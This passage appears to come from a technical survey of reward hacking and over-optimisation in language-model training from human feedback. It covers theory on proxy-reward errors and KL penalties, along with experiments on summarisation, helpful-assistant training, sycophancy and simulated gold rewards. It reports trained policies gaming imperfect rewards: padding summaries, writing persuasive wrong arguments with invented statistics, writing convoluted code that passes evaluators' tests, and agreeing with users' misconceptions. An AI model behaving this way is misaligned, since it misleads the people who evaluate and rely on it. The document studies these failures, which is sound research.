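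Whether further optimisation helps depends partly on how heavy the tail of the reward's error is relative to the tail of true quality. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, the law is "weak" when further optimisation is useless for the goal and "strong" when it is harmful, and the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal decides which applies. According to the summary in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation remains useful in the cases El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied if quality has a heavier tail than the error. A reward model can therefore make some very large mistakes without harm if even larger differences in quality are more common.

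Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty need not prevent the policy from favoring such rare answers. Suppose the probability that an answer scores above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives these answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of mean reward with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, it still gains at least 10 points, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its answers are unchanged, so their average quality barely changes. With an exponential tail, where the probability is $e^{-t}$, either policy would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

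The same holds for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, whether or not the error is independent of quality. It also holds for a language model that writes one token at a time, if the reward depends only on the finished text. The theorem proves only that these policies exist, so training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed $\beta$, reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which may still improve quality. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a target value, because the policy can then keep raising its reward by making its exploits more extreme. A bounded reward would rule out the problem but could create another. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

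Their tests found little sign of heavy tails in practice. They used two open reward models, one based on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and the other with 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random strings looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings also found nothing worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the KL divergence by 13 nats and the reward by less than 0.03 of a point. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and both models are small by current standards. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

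Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit if quality is unbounded and the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of quality. But Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors were not independent of quality.

### Errors that depend on the answer

A reward model can be right on average at every level of quality and still select worse answers when the threshold is raised. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly, but it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to answers within one standard deviation of the mean. If a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold, their mean quality is about 0.74 for a threshold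 of 1 but about 0.3 for a threshold of 4. Hardly any answers are good enough to score above 4 on merit, but many ordinary ones do so because of the noise. Kwa and colleagues say that mean quality approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because the best of the ordinary answers need the least noise to pass. Their point still stands, since mean quality would have grown without limit if the noise had been the same size but independent of quality.

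Where a proxy reward makes errors can matter more than how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Wahi compares two flawed proxies on the same five answers. The reference policy's average quality is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first proxy overrates two poor answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Best-of-*n* at first improves quality, to 0.68 with eight samples, and then lowers it towards 0.10 as it selects the rare answers more often. The second proxy overrates a worthless answer that the reference policy already gives half the time. Quality falls from the start and is close to zero with eight samples. A policy that always gives this answer is only 0.69 nats from the reference policy, closer than the policy that achieved the best result with the first proxy.

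A KL limit does restrict the damage when errors are bounded. Wahi shows that if the difference between proxy and true reward spans $M$ points, its average can change by at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For the second proxy, $M$ is 0.95, so a policy 0.69 nats away can add at most 0.56 to the average overestimate, and always giving the worthless answer adds 0.46. The bound is useful when the drift is small, but here it permits nearly all the harm the proxy could cause.

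In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan define reward hacking through the combination in Gans's example: the proxy correlates with true reward under the reference policy, but optimising it leaves the policy with less true reward than it had at the start. They prove that a penalty on chi-squared divergence can guarantee an improvement in true reward even though nobody observes it. This divergence is

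$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\right)^2\right].$$

Chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratio, so it increases sharply when a rare answer becomes common. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% produces a chi-squared divergence of about 100, but a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats.

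The case of a single prompt shows why the guarantee is possible. With a chi-squared penalty in place of the KL penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(1+\frac{r(y)-\bar r}{2\beta}\right),$$

where $\bar r$ is the reference policy's mean reward, as long as the penalty is strong enough to keep every probability above zero. The gain in mean quality is then $\mathrm{Cov}(V,r)/2\beta$, with the covariance taken over the *reference policy's* answers. Developers can estimate this covariance before training by having people judge a sample of those answers. With a KL penalty, they would need the covariance at every later stage as well.

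In Gans's example, the weakest chi-squared penalty for which this formula holds gives a quality of 0.88 and leaves the bad answer at 4.5%. With weaker penalties, the bad answer would eventually dominate, so $\beta$ still has to be chosen well whichever divergence is used. For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. In their experiments, this often achieved more true reward than a KL penalty.

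### The shapes a quality curve can take

For best-of-*n*, the whole curve follows from the average quality of answers at each proxy percentile. Let $q(u)$ be the average quality at percentile $u$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean quality with *n* samples is then

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

As *n* grows, the weight moves towards the highest percentiles, so the curve eventually depends only on the top-scoring answers.

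Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways quality can change as a proxy reward is optimised harder. Quality improves steadily if higher proxy scores go with better answers among both the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring answers. If higher scores go with better answers at the low end but worse ones at the high end, quality rises to a peak and then declines. In the reverse case, which they call "reward grokking", quality declines and then improves. If higher scores go with worse answers at both ends, quality declines from the start.

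They also claim to prove that no other shape is possible for any bounded true reward, so that the curve can turn at most once, but this is too strong. Suppose that the only acceptable answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and those in the top 1%. The answer with the highest proxy reward is then acceptable 41% of the time with one sample, 63% with three, 29% with 25 and 87% with 200, so the curve turns twice. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with *n*. Applied correctly, the theorem supports the narrower result that the curve over *n* has at most one peak if average quality has a single peak as the proxy percentile rises.

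Whether quality has only one peak as *n* increases matters for deciding when to stop. If it does, a developer who increases *n* until measured quality first drops will find the best setting. Otherwise, a better setting may lie at a larger *n*, and quality that has risen so far may still fall later.

Errors confined to the top of the scale are particularly easy to miss. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. If the error affects the top 5%, best-of-*n* returns an affected answer 19% of the time with four samples and 92% of the time with fifty. With about fifty or more samples, a well-tuned softer rule, which picks among the samples at random but favours high scores, achieved about 10% more true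 reward than best-of-*n*.

### Does every imperfect reward eventually do harm?

Some descriptions of reward hacking suggest that it is inevitable. Wang and colleagues call it "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", meaning that a score cannot hold everything people value. Khalaf and colleagues title their theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although the theorem allows steady improvement as one outcome.

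Optimizing an imperfect reward hard does not always reduce the true reward. Wahi gives the simplest example, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the best policy is the same.

Losing information need not be harmful either. Suppose a reward model rounds true quality down to a whole number. Best-of-*n* can no longer distinguish 7.2 from 7.9, and it stops improving once all its choices fall in the top band. But it never picks an answer from a lower band over one from a higher band, so average quality doesn't fall as *n* grows. Average quality doesn't fall under exponential reweighting either, or with any other proxy that never decreases as quality rises. Such a proxy's covariance with quality cannot be negative, whichever answers the policy gives.

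*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) provides the best theoretical support for the pessimistic view. The paper calls a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise expected proxy reward while lowering expected true reward. If policies may give answers with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only in the trivial cases where one of the rewards is constant or the two rank all policies identically.

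A proxy reward can rank every answer correctly and still favor a policy with a lower expected true reward. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. A policy that gives the best answer 80% of the time and the worst 20% of the time earns an average of 0.8 on both measures. A policy that always gives the middle answer earns a higher proxy reward, 0.9, but a true reward of only 0.5. Expected reward is an average over answers, weighted by how often the policy gives each one. Unless one reward is a rescaled copy of the other, some change in those weights will raise one average and lower the other.

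The result is much weaker when there are fewer policies to choose from. If the policy must pick one of these three answers and always give it, the proxy ranks all three correctly and is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, with a correction, a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that a useful unhackable proxy exists for almost any finite set of policies, though a developer's reward model may not be one of them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set to two policies, the reference policy and the optimised one. The proxy then passes if the optimised policy's true reward is no lower than the reference policy's, which is closer to what a developer wants to know.

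The impossibility result concerns what could happen between some pair of policies, but training may never move between them. In the example with proxy rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the proxy overrates the middle answer, but this does no lasting harm because unrestricted optimisation leads to the best answer.

The problem can return with real models. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a model cannot learn to give the best answer reliably. Training could then produce a policy that attempts the best answer and fails badly a fifth of the time, or one that gives a safe, middling answer. These are the two policies compared above, and the worse one scores higher on the proxy. A reward model that ranks answers correctly may therefore also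 need to measure accurately how much better one answer is than another, which pairwise accuracy does not test.

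## Experiments judged by people

Mathematically, a policy's reward can keep rising while people come to like its answers less, but only human raters can confirm that this happens. Stiennon and colleagues ran an early test on their summarisation models. The models trained on feedback had at most 6.7 billion parameters, so their win rates are out of date, but the labellers' judgments show that training produced a real gain that was later lost.

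### From improvement to over-optimisation

The labellers compared each model's summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, 43% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the users' summaries. The feedback model improved most on coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary kept.

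The improvement carried over to news articles, although the feedback training used only Reddit posts. Labellers rated the 6.7-billion-parameter model's news summaries almost as highly as the much longer ones from a model fine-tuned on news. A policy that had merely learned to exploit its reward model's errors on Reddit posts would probably not have done so well.

To find out how far optimisation could go, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalties against an earlier version of the reward model. Labellers again compared the policies' summaries with the Reddit users' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the labellers' preference fell further behind what the reward model predicted, and then the summaries got worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

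This is the over-optimisation that theory describes, measured with people. But the sweep used a single reward model that the team later replaced, so a developer can't use it to predict where the peak will be for another one. Stiennon and colleagues found that the peak depends on the proxy. When they ran best-of-*n* with ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

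Agreement rates suggest why. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs when both summaries came from supervised models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when both came from a feedback-trained model. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of these pairs. Even the researchers agreed with one another on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons, between two varied samples from a single feedback-trained policy. An evaluator that works well on ordinary answers can therefore become useless on better ones, partly because the remaining differences are harder for anyone to judge.

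### Where the reward model and the raters disagreed

Stiennon and colleagues looked for specific faults in the reward model by asking labellers to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84.1%). When a summary was paired with a version that swapped the roles of the people in the post, the model scored the correct one higher 97.2% of the time.

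The reward model handled length poorly. When an improving edit made the summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. That gap is about fourteen percentage points, compared with about one point across all edits. The weakness didn't show in overall accuracy because most of the edits in the test were not of this kind.

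The policies wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users and the supervised model did. The extra length accounted for about five points of their win rate against the Reddit users' summaries, and for about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's lead over the supervised model of the same size. The 48-token limit left little room for padding, but a chatbot has no such limit.

People also liked the shortening edits less than improving edits in general. Perhaps those edits improved the summaries less, or perhaps people have a milder form of the same bias towards length. If they do, a human win rate will detect only part of the padding. Replacing people with AI judges does not solve this problem, because AI judges often favour length too.

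Choosing different judges can matter more than correcting for length. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) is the earlier project whose summaries pleased the labellers but not the researchers. Its labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the trained model copied heavily. The optimisation had worked, since the policy gave the labellers what they liked, and by a win rate based on their votes it would have counted as a success. The researchers discovered the problem only because they read the summaries themselves and had a different idea of quality.

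### Two reward models from the same raters

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) looked for over-optimisation without asking people to judge every version of the policy. They split the human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then used one model to train the policy and held out the other. This is the Anthropic experiment from Lambert's lecture.

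The two reward models gave similar average scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the training reward model scored the policy higher than the held-out one did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The gap shows that some of the later reward came from errors specific to one half of the data. The answers weren't necessarily getting worse, since the held-out score can keep rising, but more slowly, after the scores diverge.

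The test also can't detect an error that both halves share. If crowdworkers tend to pick the longer answer, both reward models will learn to favour length, and the two scores can rise together while the policy pads its answers. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so a shared misunderstanding would also have affected both models. Agreement between the two scores is evidence that the policy has not exploited random errors in the data. Checking whether the raters were wrong requires evidence other than their preferences.

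### Answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies on imperfect rewards for two tasks with known correct answers. They asked people to judge the outputs before and after training, which let them measure approval and correctness separately.

In the first task, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. An evaluator had three minutes with the passage and the argument to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the policy wrote a Python program to solve a problem. An evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it and write tests for it.

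Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and ten experienced student programmers for the programming task. They had dropped applicants who performed badly in a trial, and they paid more for correct verdicts. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

Wen and colleagues trained two policies for the reading task, each with a different reward model. One reward model was specific to the task and was trained on the judgments of people who evaluated similar arguments with no time limit. The other was general and was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this because evaluators in a pilot study wrote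 an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between evaluators.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
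| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, and their error rate rose much more than their approval rate. If correctness stayed the same, the share of outputs they wrongly accepted must have risen by about 11 percentage points, and the share they wrongly rejected by about 5. In the other two cases, wrong acceptances account for essentially all the extra errors.

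The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the policy was trained as before. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both times. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

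After training, mistakes were harder to see in both the arguments and the programs. The policy's earlier arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. The later ones were more consistent, and one included invented statistics that an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The wrong programs became more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was easier to read and the evaluator quickly found the error.

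Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward, which they gave only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted grew far less. So the policies became misleading when they could earn reward by looking right, and reinforcement learning does not mislead people by itself.

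The programming result partly follows from the design. A policy rewarded for passing the two simplest tests will get better at passing simple tests, which are the kind the evaluators wrote. A developer with a fuller set of tests would use it. The reading result with Chatbot Arena votes is harder to dismiss, because developers do train on preferences of this kind. But it comes from a single policy with 7 billion parameters, built on Llama 2, a model from 2023.

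### Answers that agree with the user

Wen and colleagues' evaluators tried to find the truth and failed. Raters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the user, and AI systems can learn to exploit this by agreeing with users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was sycophantic.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the origin of sycophancy in the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted the raters' choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

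Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. However, no feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful answers when other features were equal. GPT-4 labelled the features, so its mistakes may have distorted some of the estimates.

Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and paired an answer that explained the mistake with one that convincingly agreed with the user. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher for almost half of the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful answer only corrected the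 user, without explanation, the reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues produced these unusually persuasive agreeing answers by prompting a model to be sycophantic and using a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. Wen and colleagues object that this shows what a model can do when told to mislead, not what ordinary training produces.

Ordinary optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the policy was less likely to give in to users' wrong suggestions or repeat their mistakes. During its own reinforcement learning, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on their writing depended more on whether they said they liked it. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

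More recent measurements also make it hard to attribute sycophancy to preference training alone. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open checkpoints from five model families. Base models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected to it, but every post-trained checkpoint sometimes did. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference optimisation, so the behaviour can begin before any reward model is involved. If it does, a reward that only mildly discourages it will leave much of it in place.

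### Answers people like that do them no good

Unlike crowdworkers who judge someone else's misconception, users have a stake in their own, and they may approve of an answer that harms them. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticize research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both what people thought of validating answers and how the answers affected them.

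They first tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set consisted of 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was either critical or about as sycophantic as commercial systems.

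In all three experiments, people rated the validating replies higher for quality, by roughly 9% to 15%. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the live chats, participants' belief that they were right was 25% higher with the sycophantic chatbot, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 10% lower. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received validation.

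A developer who trained on these quality ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to make amends. The raters really did prefer those replies, so even a reward model that predicted their preferences accurately would push the policy in the wrong direction. However, Cheng and colleagues set the chatbot's behaviour themselves and did not train a policy on the ratings, so their experiments show that the incentive exists, but they did not test its effect on training.

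The design limits how much harm the results establish. There was no neutral reply, so the experiments compared validation with disapproval, and people who disliked the critical chatbot may have disliked being criticised without wanting flattery. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point because readers had agreed on who was wrong, although those readers all came from one website used mostly by Americans. All participants lived in the United States.

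Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions right after a single exchange. A person might rate the same advice differently a month later, after losing a friend over it. Developers usually collect preferences even earlier, while the conversation is still on the screen.

### Would better raters close the gap?

People with more time, better tools or more expertise might not be fooled by the answers that misled the raters in these studies. Three minutes is a short time to check an argument about a long passage, and Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers could not look anything up.

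This must be partly true for Wen and colleagues' tasks. Groups of three to five people working without a time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions, and other people wrote the full sets of programming tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Enough human effort could therefore expose these errors. The results of policies trained on the true reward show that this effort is also useful in training.

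Some extra effort in labelling and evaluation did not stop evaluators from being misled. The task-specific reward model was trained on labels from evaluators with no time limit, yet its policy produced the largest rise in errors on the reading task. Careful labels for ordinary arguments did not prevent the policy from finding misleading ones. The programming evaluators had relevant skills, ten minutes and the ability to run the code, but they still accepted nearly half of the trained policy's wrong programs. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability or vary the time limit, so we can't tell from their data how much more ability or time would have been enough.

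Pooling several opinions helps a little. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority vote of three labellers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time when they discussed a comparison, and 65% to 80% of the time without discussion. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also lead people to adopt a colleague's mistake, and you can't tell from the agreement rate which happened. Discussion also takes much longer than a single vote. The team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

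Sharma and colleagues compared the Claude 2 reward model with an ideal judge that always prefers a truthful answer. They prompted a model to agree with the hardest misconceptions and drew 4,096 answers to each. The reward model picked an answer that agreed with the misconception in about 75% of cases. The ideal judge would have done so in only about 25%, where none of the samples was truthful, so most of the failures were due to the judging. However, the ideal judge already knew the truth, and a human fact-checker with internet access would fall somewhere between it and the reward model.

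AI assistance could make expert checking cheaper, for example if a second model criticises the answer or argues the other side. Wen and colleagues note that most tests of such help do not use the subtle, misleading errors that matter here. An assistant that finds obvious bugs may not help with a program whose bugs are all subtle.

Better tools are less relevant to Cheng and colleagues' result, because their participants weren't trying to check a fact. People rated a reply lower when they were told it came from an AI, but the reply changed their views of the conflict as much as one they were told a person had written. An outside expert, such as a counsellor, might judge the advice better than the person receiving it. The model would then be trained on something other than the user's preference, and someone would have to decide when the expert should overrule the user.

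### How much a human evaluation can detect

Cost also limits how many comparisons researchers can collect, and therefore how small a difference they can detect. If 250 independent comparisons give a win rate near 50%, its standard error is 3.2 percentage points. Two checkpoints tested separately, with 250 comparisons each, would have to differ by nearly nine points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Wen and colleagues used 250 questions for each task, which was enough to detect the large changes they found but would not be enough to find the point in training when approval began to rise faster than correctness.

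Detecting a two-point difference takes about 4,800 comparisons per checkpoint, and being reasonably sure of detecting it takes about twice as many. Ten checkpoints would need at least 48,000 comparisons, about three-quarters of the 64,832 in the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released. Collecting their training labels took thousands of hours. The real requirement may be higher because repeated judgements by the same person are not fully independent. Only ten people judged Wen and colleagues' programs, and the test comparing their error rates before and after the model's training was only just significant (p = 0.049).

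Most human studies therefore test a policy at one or two points. Wen and colleagues compared only the start and end of training, so they could not tell whether an intermediate checkpoint was more accurate than either. Stiennon and colleagues' sweep covers more points, but for only one reward model and one task. Researchers have had to use a gold reward in place of human raters to trace many such curves with different reward models and amounts of training data.

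## Experiments with a simulated ground truth

With a gold reward, researchers can score far more answers than human raters could. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. The total, over a million, is about sixteen times the number of human comparisons in the dataset released by Stiennon and colleagues.

### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the demonstrations written for InstructGPT. This policy answered each instruction twice, and InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, picked the answer it scored higher. They held out a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised the policy against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-*n*, and scored the optimised policy's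 answers with the gold model.

A developer's reward model is probably too simple to reproduce human preferences exactly, however much data it is trained on. The proxies are smaller than the gold model because, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small model that imitates a large reward model is in a similar position.

In one example, Gao and colleagues asked the policy what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a 12-million-parameter proxy to rank its answers. The top-ranked of ten answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top-ranked of a hundred was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The trend is jagged for single questions like this one and becomes smooth only when the scores are averaged over many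 questions.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

On average, gold reward rose at first and later fell, while proxy reward went on rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold curves with $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-*n* they fit

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward, measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The coefficient $a$ sets the early rate of improvement, and $b$ sets how fast that rate falls with further optimisation. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the method.

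The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-*n*, $a - 2bd = 0$, so

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so

$$d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,e^{a/b-1}.$$

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-*n*, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The table below works through one example of each. The coefficients are illustrative, not Gao and colleagues' fitted values.

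| | Best-of-*n*, *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* at the peak | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| KL at the peak | 4 nats | 20 nats |
| Gold gain at the peak | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| KL at which the whole gain has gone | 16 nats | 148 nats |
| KL at the peak if *b* is 0.15 | 7 nats | 106 nats |

For best-of-*n*, 4 nats corresponds to about 147 samples and 16 nats to about 24 million, so few developers would ever draw enough samples to lose the whole gain. A reinforcement learning run has no such built-in limit, because it can continue for as long as the developer pays for computing time.

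The last row matters most in practice. In the reinforcement learning formula, the position of the peak depends exponentially on $a/b$, so a modest error in $b$ shifts the estimated peak a long way. If a developer trains to 106 nats believing $b$ is 0.15, but it is really 0.2, they get 38% of the available gain. The opposite mistake, stopping at 20 nats when the peak is at 106, still gets 80%. If these curves are roughly right, it is safer to stop early than late. Smaller errors in the stopping point matter less. Stopping anywhere from half to one and a half times the best KL keeps at least 91% of the peak gain under the first formula and 95% under the second.

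Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-*n* formula unusually well. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores in a new experiment with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails there. They tried alternatives with a finite slope, but one extrapolated worse and the other needed an extra coefficient. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which a developer can see during training.

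Individual training runs can be less regular than these curves. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) follows the gold ratings of a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against reward models of five sizes. It does not claim that the ratings improve at every step or for every reward model size. In some runs the policy's KL divergence falls from one checkpoint to the next, and the paper does not present its plots as a validated KL budget.

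### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation. With the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, they could keep $a$ the same for every proxy and let only $b$ fall as the proxy grew. In the formula, a lower $b$ gives a higher and later peak. They could therefore predict the best attainable gold score for a reward model of a given size. They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, and interpret the decline in $b$ as a sign that reward models handle unfamiliar answers steadily better as they grow.

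More data also helped, but less predictably. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The extra comparisons also substantially improved the gold score after optimisation, while the repeated passes did not improve it at all. Larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as small ones to start learning. Gao and colleagues suspect that this is a quirk of their setup, because it contradicts other findings within OpenAI.

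They also wondered whether validation loss alone could predict how well a reward model withstands optimisation, whatever its size and training data. If so, a developer could compare reward models without optimising against any of them. Their evidence was weak, and Gans's three-answer example shows that validation loss alone cannot predict this in general.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. They saw similar results with a much larger proxy. The similar peaks and gaps are harder to explain, because one might expect a more capable policy to find more of the proxy's errors, or to find them sooner. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both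 are far smaller than the policies that developers train today.

### The KL penalty as a way of stopping early

Most of Gao and colleagues' PPO runs had no KL penalty. To test its effect, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with penalties of several strengths. At any given KL divergence, gold reward was about the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a lower KL, which had much the same effect as stopping the unpenalised run at that KL.

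At the same KL, runs with the penalty earned more proxy reward than runs without it but showed no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was wider. A developer who judged the penalty by proxy reward per nat of KL would have overestimated its usefulness.

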